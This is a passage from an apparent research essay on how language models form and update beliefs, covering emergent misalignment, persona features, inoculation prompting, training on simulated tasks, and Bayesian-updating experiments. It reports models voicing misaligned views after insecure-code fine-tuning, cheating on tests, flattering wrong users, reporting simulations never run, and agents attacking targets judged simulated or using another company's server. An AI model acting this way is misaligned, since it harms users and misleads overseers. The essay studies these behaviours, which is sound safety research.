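The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 examples were enough, and that the effect largely disappeared when the same code was said to be for a security course. On the persona account, this is because someone who slips flaws into a customer's program is probably not a good person, but someone who writes flawed code for a class may well be.

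Repeated insecure code can indicate malice even if most insecure code comes from careless people. Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is competent and honest, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious, and that these characters put unrequested flaws into 0.1%, 20% and 60% of their programs. After one flawed program, the probability of carelessness is 72% and that of malice is 24%. Each further flawed program triples the odds of malice over carelessness. After ten flawed programs and no sound ones, those odds are more than 6,500 to 1.

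The same arithmetic is a problem for the literal version of the account. After 6,000 flawed programs, no doubt should remain, yet Betley and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. These results do not refute the account, because a malicious character might often behave well and gradient descent changes a model in small steps. But they support the direction of the change much better than its size. The account may also rely partly on hindsight. If the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said that careless programmers usually mean well. A similar excuse would have been harder to find if the bird names had moved the model to the 21st century.

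### Where the characters come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for text that could be the source of the bad characters. In four models with public weights, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Amplifying a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. When the researchers matched the features against a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Some of an agent's conduct may therefore come from people who wrote about villains to entertain readers. But a match shows only that a document resembles a feature, not that such documents created it.

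Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical responses, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The resulting differences in the model's activations overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. One fine-tuning run normally led to 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the directions shared across subjects from the activations throughout that run reduced the figure to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

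Two of Nadaf's other results fit the persona account less well. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have stayed harmless because it learned so little. And in Nadaf's runs with insecure code, the explanation about a security course did not reduce misalignment. Models trained with it gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, against 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained without it. The first training step pushed harder towards misalignment without the explanation, as the account predicts, but the difference was small. These results all come from a single model that had already been through post-training, so they cannot show that the structure dates from pretraining.

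*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to this style of explanation because it depends on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. The paper instead compares the model's internal representations and asks whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising given the base model.

Other experiments suggest that even if the examples act as evidence, they cannot be the whole explanation, because the learning algorithm also contributes, as it does in pretraining. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed an unsafe persona on the subject of their fine-tuning and on other subjects. After a standard transformation of the rates, the relationship was often close to a straight line. But for all ten pairs of subjects, the line was steeper when the researchers allowed only early layers of the network to change than when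 they allowed only deep ones. Bayes' rule cannot account for this difference, since the choice of layers does not alter what the examples are evidence for.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, but it still took on traits of the characters it resembled. In one case, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, and the Assistant learned to do the same. A defender of the persona account can reply that the stories changed what the model expects of helpful characters in general. If that is right, a developer who filters only the dialogues will miss some of the data that shapes the Assistant.

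### Changing what an example is evidence for

If training examples are evidence about a character, developers should be able to change the examples' effect by changing the prompts that go with them. Two groups tested this in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented most of the emergent misalignment from three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow tasks. For the insecure-code dataset, a longer instruction also worked when it included the statement that the model's code often contains a subtle error, but not when the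 researchers replaced that statement with a harmless one.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that pass the one visible test but fail others. When the training prompts asked for that kind of program, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often under ordinary prompts.

In the Bayesian explanation, a good assistant and a bad one would both write bad code when the prompt asks for it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the example hardly changes the odds. Tan and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that the instruction makes the response less surprising and unsurprising examples change the weights less. Both explanations predict a smaller change, so the method's success doesn't show which is right.

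Whether training data is surprising to a model depends on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after that training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic researchers. Cheating on training tasks made a model more broadly misaligned, but training it on documents that separated this kind of cheating from bad behaviour eliminated the effect.

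Some prompts brought the broad misalignment back in Tan and colleagues' inoculated models, and this remains unexplained. "You write insecure code" had this effect, although the researchers had not used it in training and it is not an instruction to do anything malicious outside of programming.

### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible relationships between the Assistant and the network that portrays it. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other end, an alien agent plays the Assistant and could stop. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters based on what training rewarded.

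Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a character who lies about them, or to switch, only when asked about them, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second case matters for audits because the system would be acting on different beliefs from one question to the next, even though no character would be lying.

The internal evidence for the persona account also has gaps. Researchers have found features that exist only after post-training, though in one comparison they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues add that present methods may interpret features inherited from pretraining more easily, which would make inheritance look more common than it is. They also expect more reinforcement learning to allow behaviour that doesn't come from any character, although they did not notice the account getting worse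 during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* takes this last concern further. It grants that the persona account is roughly true of present systems, but argues that the training text contains no real superintelligent AI to imitate. A model pushed to that level by reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate, and the training would introduce its own biases. A commenter replies that the change would be gradual, so traits that developers had reinforced all along should mostly persist. Neither side offers an experiment. The argument also applies, in a modest form, to existing agents. Nobody has written much about how a helpful person behaves while controlling a hundred terminals at once, so the reward and the learning algorithm have more influence there on what the system assumes.

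### Tasks that are always simulated and solvable

Agents learn to operate software by practising. Nearly all their practice tasks are probably simulations, because mistakes in a simulation are harmless. Nearly all are probably also solvable, because a task that no attempt can solve produces no reward to learn from. What this teaches an agent about its surroundings is largely conjecture.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Wichers and colleagues. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a solution that is always right. Afterwards, the model tended to agree with users who were wrong. The results with inoculation prompts suggest that the model had learned something about users, and not only a habit of agreeing from training responses that all praised the user. Most prompts that asserted the user was right reduced the later agreement, whereas most that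 only asked for praise did not. This evidence is fragile, because changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to agentic tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes Anthropic work in which standard alignment training made a model safe on chat-like prompts, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

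The rest of this argument is conjecture, though the KL formula helps to make it precise. Suppose an agent can check whether a target is real before it attacks. If all the training tasks are simulated, the check never changes the right action, and the time it takes lowers the reward by, say, 0.05. If the starting model checks half the time, the trained model will check 49% of the time when β is 1, but only 8% of the time when β is 0.02. Training would have mostly removed a precaution that looked useless, without anyone deciding to remove it. An observer who estimated the agent's effective prior from its actions would then find something close to a belief that everything is simulated, even if the agent has not come to believe this.

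Training only on solvable tasks raises a different problem, because the agent can learn to assume that a solution always exists. Suppose there are three possible routes to a goal, and the third goes through another company's server. An agent that has only seen solvable tasks gives each route a probability of one third, so when the first two fail, it is certain that the third will work. An agent that allows a 40% chance that the task has no solution, and 20% for each route, would give the third a probability of 20/60, or about 33%, after the same failures. Those failures should suggest giving up, but they would push the first agent towards using the other company's server, which it ought to avoid.

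Pretraining works against both effects, since the text describes many real servers and failed projects. Nothing above establishes how much of this influence survives post-training in a commercial agent. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic itself searched for a cause in its training.

Inoculation prompting suggests one possible remedy, which is to label every simulated task plainly as simulated. The agent might then tie its expectations about simulated tasks to the label instead of applying them everywhere. This would extend results about language, tone and cheating to a rather different kind of expectation. The label would also be dangerous, because anyone who described a real system as a simulation, even by mistake, could bring back everything the agent had learned to do in simulations, much as a single line about insecure code brought back the misalignment in Tan and colleagues' models.

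## How prompts and new evidence move the belief

An agent's prompt may contain evidence about whether a machine is simulated, such as a label marking it as simulated or a log file indicating that it is real. If the agent revised its probabilities by Bayes' rule, an auditor who knew its prior and its likelihood ratios could work out what it would conclude from any set of clues. If it revised them in some other way, even a good prior would guarantee little about its later beliefs, because each new clue could introduce an error.

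### Coin flips and short memories

Coin flips make a good test because anyone can calculate the right answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small models with public weights. The models were versions of Gemma 2, Phi, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMoE, with and without training to follow instructions, and the Pythia series, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model favoured heads when prompted with an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on".

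The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. This had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. When the stated rate was 20%, that was an error of 40 to 60 percentage points. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

Putting actual flips in the prompt had more effect. Three flips reduced the error significantly, but even 100 did not remove it. Larger Pythia models learned no better from the flips than smaller ones, and the largest was often worse.

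To see how the models updated, the researchers also used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. A Bayesian with a standard prior can predict the next flip by counting. The prior acts like a number of imaginary flips, say 7 heads and 3 tails, and each real flip adds 1 to one of the counts. The predicted chance of heads is the heads count divided by the total. Plain counting did not match the models' predictions well, but the fit was much better when both counts shrank by a factor γ before each new flip, so that old flips gradually lost weight.

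Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update more or less correctly, with a "slight discount factor", and that most of the models' errors come from bad priors. But the discounts they fitted are more than slight. If the discount factor γ stays constant, the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), so the model can retain only that many flips' worth of evidence.

| Model | Fitted γ | Evidence retained, in flips |
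|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

With Llama's γ of 0.88, estimates for a fair coin would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, however many flips the model saw. For a Bayesian who counted all flips equally, the standard deviation would fall to 5 points after 100 flips.

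Whether this is faulty updating depends on what the prior includes. Someone who expects a coin's bias to change should discount old flips, and here the bias did change. But it's hard to see what text would teach OLMoE to expect a change every flip or two. If agents treated clues about their surroundings the same way, a warning sign they read early in a long task would have almost no effect on their beliefs by the end.

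### Expected future belief

Bayes' rule also limits how an agent can expect its own beliefs to change. Suppose an agent assigns "real" a probability of 17% and is about to run a check.

- There is a 30% chance that the check finds something and "real" rises to 45%, and a 70% chance that it finds nothing and "real" falls to 5%.
- On average, "real" will then be at 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 5% = 17%, where it started.

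An agent that expects its probability to average 25% after the check should already assign 25%. Each of a Bayesian's probabilities is a martingale, meaning its expected future value always equals its present value.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models update on the data in a prompt as a Bayesian would. They gave a model some data, had it generate more data of the same kind, and checked whether its average prediction changed as it did so. It shouldn't, because a model can't learn anything new from data it made up. In the paper's example, a drug company has results for 50 of its 100 trial patients and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the model's average prediction for patient 100 differs from its prediction for patient 51, the answer depends on the order in which the company asks about interchangeable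 patients.

Falck and colleagues tested models ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed the test for Bayesian behavior when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task about symptoms and disease.

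Passing the test would not have shown that it is. The discounting rule from the coin experiments satisfies the martingale property for any value of γ, even one low enough to give a model a very short memory. For example, suppose the counts are 3 heads and 2 tails, so that heads has a probability of 60%, and γ is 0.5. Another head would raise the probability to 2.5/3.5, or 71%, and a tail would lower it to 1.5/3.5, or 43%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 71% + 0.4 × 43%, which is 60% again.

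Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for violations of the martingale property in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one sequence, so that each answer could depend on the previous ones. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, and fine-tuning also reduced it. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove there is one. It's unclear whether the model's first answer or the probabilities it settles on would better predict how it acts.

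### The order of the evidence

If the order of some observations carries no information, a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in any order. Language models often don't, since they read text as a sequence and keep track of positions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that the important question is how much accuracy it costs. Let b be the correct Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when it reads the evidence in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

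average of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J,

where J is never negative and measures the cost of using a single order. Suppose the correct probability is 50%, and the model gives 40% after reading the evidence in one order and 60% after the reverse. The average prediction is perfect, but each single prediction costs about 0.03 bits.

The measured losses were about this size. After 256 examples of a two-way random choice, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian answer. For a four-way choice, they lost 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Before measuring these losses, the researchers mixed a small uniform component into the models' predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. In the two-way case, the 7B model's probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. Its predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the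 raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few examples. This is decent evidence that the model uses something like a prior, since a predictor using only raw frequencies would give zero probability to any outcome that had not yet occurred.

An error that adds little to the average loss can still change a decision. The agent from the first section attacks when its probability for "real" is below 25%. Suppose the correct probability is 20%, but the agent arrives at 15% after reading its files in one order and 26% after reading them in another. It attacks in the first case and holds off in the second. Each error adds only about 0.014 bits of loss, less than the 7B model lost on coin-like data. A deployed agent normally reads its files in a single order, so a low average loss across orders doesn't prevent such errors. Chlon and colleagues show that averaging a model's predictions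 over several orders lowers the expected loss, but this requires running the model several times.

### Wind tunnels

Nobody knows the exact posterior that a model should reach on ordinary text. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", for which they could calculate the posterior.

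In one task, each sequence uses a new secret code that pairs 20 symbols with 20 others, one to one. The network is given some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new symbol. After 16 pairs, four partners remain, and the correct prediction gives each of them 25%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network can't memorise them. A network with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct amount of uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. Another network had to track a process that moves between five hidden states. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, which is still small but almost 400 times as large.

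The type of network also mattered. LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, did almost as well as transformers on the secret codes but failed on the hidden states. This difference is the learning algorithm's contribution, described earlier, and here it affects how the network updates as well as the belief it starts with.

These results show that a transformer can learn to do Bayesian inference almost exactly. But Agarwal and colleagues drew the training and test tasks from the same distribution, so the network's prior was correct by construction. An agent's prior may be wrong in an unfamiliar setting.

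A follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), shows how updating can fail even when the prior is correct. A network was given two hypotheses about a secret code on 16 symbols. The code was either a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same number of places around a circle, or any one-to-one code. Only 16 rotations exist, so pairs that all fit the same rotation are strong evidence for the first hypothesis. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian gives "rotation" 94% after two such pairs and 99.5% after three.

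When the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, the network came close to the correct answers, with an average error of 0.12 bits. The researchers then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols whose order changed in every sequence, and gave the order in a key at the start of each one. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times as large also failed. The network had no difficulty with arbitrary symbols if their meaning stayed the same throughout training, or if it could recognise the code without arithmetic. So the network failed at a very simple task even though it had the right prior and all the evidence it needed, because it couldn't work out what the evidence implied.

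Dalal and colleagues also tested frontier language models on the same tasks. The models' answers moved in the right direction, but their errors were about 55 times those of the purpose-trained network. That figure is rough because the researchers had to estimate the language models' probabilities from a few top tokens or a small number of samples.

### How far reasoning helps

Results on whether larger models update better are mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the changes in models' probabilities with the changes that Bayes' rule implies. The two were more strongly correlated in larger models, and the strength of that correlation itself had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The models also tended to update too little. Correlation doesn't measure this, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still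 score 1.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games in which they had to infer an opponent's type or hidden card. Researchers applied the same measure to the models' stated beliefs and to the beliefs in their internal activations. Both became less consistent as the games went on. The consistency of the internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple repeated games and by turn 3 in more complex ones.

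Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used two tasks to test whether a model does better when it can work through the calculation before answering. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In ProteinWorld, it runs up to six experiments to find out which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to, and the prompt contains the prior and all the probabilities it needs.

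Without reasoning, all five models failed at both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the correct answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. On ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker models did no better than guessing.

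Reasoning largely fixed this. The three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were slips in arithmetic. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent with its own probabilities for up to ten questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a suitable program and matched the Bayesian program.

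These results are encouraging about the arithmetic of updating, and newer models probably do at least as well. But ProteinWorld supplies the prior and the likelihoods. An agent that finds yesterday's customer orders on a server has to estimate how much more common such logs are on real machines than on simulated ones. If that estimate is wrong, its posterior will be wrong even if it updates correctly. In Twenty Questions the models do supply their own probabilities, but the test checks only whether those probabilities are consistent with each other, so they could pass and still be wrong.

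Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent across conversations. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each for £1.10 in total. Each ticket pays £1 if its outcome occurs, so the bettor pays out only £1 either way. When the researchers asked about related events in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers allowed such a sure profit for almost every model and type of error. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An auditor who asks each question in a fresh chat may therefore collect probabilities that no single prior could produce.

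### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

Prompts can also change the character a model portrays. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a simple account of how this happens. They filled prompts with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the answer that, for example, a psychopath would give. Separately, they steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They computed this vector by averaging the activations for answers that fit the character and subtracting the average for answers that don't.

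Their equation for the model's belief in the character is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the log odds before either intervention, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the weight of the evidence (unrelated to the γ in the coin experiments). If α were zero, all examples would count equally, as they do for a Bayesian who treats them as independent. A positive α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation for training time, described earlier, contains the same power law.

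Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With no examples, the probability of the character is about 0.25%. It rises to 27% after 25 examples, 50% after 36 and 73% after 49. The log odds change gradually, but someone who watches only the behaviour sees little change for a long time and then a rapid switch. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds would move the halfway point from 36 examples to 9.

The researchers fitted the four constants to the average behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five characters, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Predicted and observed behaviour correlated at 0.98, and the predicted and observed numbers of examples needed to reach the halfway point correlated at 0.97. The result is strong but covers only moderate steering. Beyond a certain strength the pattern no longer holds, and in at least one other model steering had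 no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. That's reasonable, but the equation would look the same if steering were a fixed piece of extra evidence. The fit supports the narrower claim that the effects of steering and the prompt add up in log odds, as expected from Bayes' rule. It also suggests that post-training can't guarantee an unwanted character will never appear, because however negative it makes b for that character, a long enough prompt will overcome it as long as the equation holds.

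### Descriptions that mislead

Like the variable names in the first section, a user's description can act as a prior, even when it's wrong. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value elsewhere. Some prompts also named a type of curve, such as quadratic or sinusoidal. With the same points, naming the correct type made predictions more accurate, and naming a wrong type made them less accurate.

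These models responded to a single sentence, whereas the base models in the coin experiments mostly ignored one. This is most likely because Lei and Cooper used larger models with instruction training, which teaches a model to act on what its user writes. This responsiveness makes honest descriptions more useful and mistaken ones more harmful.

Warning the models that many curves could fit the points made their predictions more varied, as it should, when the researchers asked about each position separately, but it had much less effect when they asked for all positions in one answer. When the models received the points one at a time, their confidence first fell and then recovered. The order of the points affected both when their confidence dipped and the final result. A standard statistical model given the same points ended in the same state regardless of their order.

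In another experiment, the misleading prior came from the model. GPT-4o had to find the lowest values of a function after trying only a few inputs. The prompt described the function only as unknown, but it was the Branin function, a common test case for optimisation methods. GPT-4o did better than the standard statistical method until Lei and Cooper moved the low points while keeping the general shape. They attribute the lost advantage to a prior suited to the familiar function. If they are right, a few familiar-looking values were enough to make GPT-4o assume something that the user had not stated and might not have noticed.

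### What deployers and users supply

The share of the effective prior that comes from the prompt varies with the model and the task. In the coin experiments, a sentence from the user barely changed base models' predictions, while a few flips changed them a good deal. In the persona experiments, users could overturn a strong initial tendency with fewer than 128 examples. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied the entire prior, and models with reasoning used it almost perfectly. So deployers and users can supply most of the prior when they provide explicit probabilities or plenty of examples. Usually they provide neither, and then most of it comes from training.

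Deployers also influence how well a model updates. They decide whether it may reason before it acts, whether it can run code, and how its files are arranged. They usually can't steer its activations unless they have access to its weights.

Training determines how much weight an agent gives the deployer's prompt, even when the deployer writes the decisive sentence. Suppose that in training, only one machine in 10,000 was real when the prompt mentioned a simulation, but one in 100 machines that this deployer labels as simulated is real. An agent that learned the first figure would need clues with a combined likelihood ratio of 9,999 to reach even odds that a machine is real, whereas a ratio of 99 would be enough with the correct figure. The agent would trust the label too much because of its training, and the deployer and developer may both be unaware of the figure it is using.

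## Recovering a prior from a model's answers

A model may state one probability and use another, so an auditor who wants to know how often an agent expects a supposedly simulated machine to be real may not find out by asking it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer a model's prior from its other answers. Psychologists have the same problem with people. Most people can guess how long a cake will be in the oven, but few could write down a probability distribution over baking times.

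### A chain of predicted lifespans

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method psychologists use on people. Its main example is how long men live.

1. The experimenter tells the model that a random man is, say, 60 and asks what age he will reach.
2. The model predicts 82.
3. The experimenter draws a new current age at random between 1 and 82, for example 31.
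4. The experimenter asks the same question about a man of 31, and the cycle repeats.

After enough rounds, the first age no longer affects the predictions, which become random draws from the model's prior over lifespans. This works only if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior and not, for example, the model's single best guess.

Suppose a predicted lifespan h comes from the prior p(h), and the experimenter then draws an age d with probability p(d | h). The pair has the joint probability p(h) p(d | h), which equals p(d) p(h | d). If the model now replaces h with a new draw from p(h | d), the pair still has the same joint distribution, so the new lifespan also comes from the prior. A chain of lifespans drawn this way therefore stays at the prior once it reaches it, and approaches the prior from any other start as long as it can get from any lifespan to any other. Statisticians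 call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

A model might believe that 25% of men die at 40 and 75% at 80. An age of 40 or less is twice as likely for a man who dies at 40, because his life covers half as many years, so such an age raises the probability of death at 40 from 25% to 40%. After a prediction of 40, the next age is always 40 or less, so the model predicts 40 again with probability 40%. After a prediction of 80, the next age is 40 or less only half the time, and an age above 40 rules out death at 40, so the model predicts 40 with probability 20%. The share of chains that predict 40 goes from 100% to 40%, 28% and 25.6% if they all start at 40, and from zero to 20%, 24% and 24.8% if they all start at 80. Both shares approach the prior of 25%.

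The experimenter's rule for drawing ages has to match the model's assumption about where the ages come from. A model that answered from a life table would not apply the factor of two. It would give 25% as the share of men alive at 31 who will die at 40, and its chain would settle at 14%. That is the correct share of short-lived men among those alive at any given moment, but it is lower than their share at birth because long-lived men are around for longer.

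### What the chains found in GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each with GPT-4. They set the temperature to 1, so the model picked each token with exactly the probability it had computed. They chose subjects that psychologists had already tested using chains of human participants. For six everyday quantities, including film earnings, the lengths of poems and the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4's most common values matched the human ones. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate these because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths made all these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs.

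We would expect a model trained on human text to match people, and the match doesn't show that GPT-4 uses the recovered prior. A better test is whether that prior predicts GPT-4's other answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this for judgments about causes. They told GPT-4 how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 did with it. GPT-4 then estimated the effect on 100 more. The chains produced a prior over the strength of such causes. The researchers put this prior into a Bayesian model and compared its predictions with GPT-4's judgments about samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments. They did the same with a uniform prior and with a "sparse and strong" prior from psychology, which favours a few powerful causes.

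| Effect of the protein | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Recovered prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the gene on | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Switches the gene on | Root-mean-square error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Switches the gene off | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Switches the gene off | Root-mean-square error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior performed best on three of the four measures, though mostly by small margins. On the fourth, it did worse than the uniform prior, which can be specified without running any chains. These results are therefore weak evidence that the method had found something GPT-4 was using.

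The researchers also asked about events that GPT-4 tended to avoid forecasting directly. They gave it a date for the arrival of human-level AI, asked when superhuman AI would follow, and drew the next arrival date from between 2024 and its answer. The median answer settled at 2042. They had nothing comparable to the causal judgments to test this figure against.

### A prior that does not exist

The strangest result came from a coin experiment in which GPT-4 saw the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The experimenters then used the predicted proportion as the coin's bias for the next 10 flips. Over the rounds, the predictions clustered near 0% and 100% heads. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 expected almost every coin to land on one side nearly every time. Chains of people show a similar pattern, so Zhu and Griffiths counted the result as a match between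 GPT-4 and people.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and merely repeats the proportion it has just seen. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100. The next ten flips then come from a coin with a 30% chance of heads. They may produce 2 heads or 5, and the model repeats that proportion. The number of heads changes from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays, because a coin with a 0% or 100% chance of heads always lands the same way.

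If ωᵢ is the number of heads in round i and N is the number of flips per round, then

ωᵢ ~ Binomial(N, ωᵢ₋₁/N), and so E[ωᵢ] = E[ωᵢ₋₁].

The expected number of heads stays at its starting value, ω₀. Every chain eventually ends at 0 or N heads, so in the long run the expected number is N times the probability of ending at all heads. That probability is therefore ω₀/N. From a start of 3 heads in 10, 30% of the chains end at all heads and 70% at all tails, and roughly two-thirds of all chains get there within 12 rounds. An experimenter who trusted the method would report a prior that doesn't exist, with two spikes whose heights depend only on the starting proportion of heads.

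Even if an effective prior is defined by behaviour, the same answer can be compatible with very different priors unless one knows how the model gets from a belief to an answer. After 3 heads in 10 flips, a Bayesian who expected lopsided coins would answer "30" if it reported its average estimate, and a Bayesian who considered every bias equally likely would also answer "30" if it reported the most probable bias. The chain method simply assumes that the model gets from belief to answer by a random draw.

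Cui and Yu test this by running the chains from different starting points. If the answers are posterior draws, the final distribution shouldn't depend on the start. They tested six models at temperature 1, with starts from 0 to 10 heads. GPT-4o mini clearly failed. Its share of chains ending at all heads rose with the starting number, as the formula predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed. The two Claude models' predictions settled into a bell shape around 50%, and Llama's leaned towards tails.

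The results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 2B are harder to classify. GPT-4o passed because its chains ended near 100% heads from every start, but it surely doesn't believe that coins always land heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads, while Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Every model passed on lifespans, perhaps because repeating the evidence would mean predicting that each man dies at his current age. The original GPT-4 was not among the six models tested, so these results don't show whether its U-shaped coin prior was false.

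Failing the test shows that a model's answers aren't posterior draws, but a model can also pass when its answers aren't posterior draws. Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to having seen ten coin flips, five heads and five tails, and it always reports its posterior mean. Its chains converge to the same distribution from every starting point, correctly centred on 50%. But that distribution has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the model's prior. An auditor would conclude that the model was much surer about coins than it is.

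### Answers that are not draws

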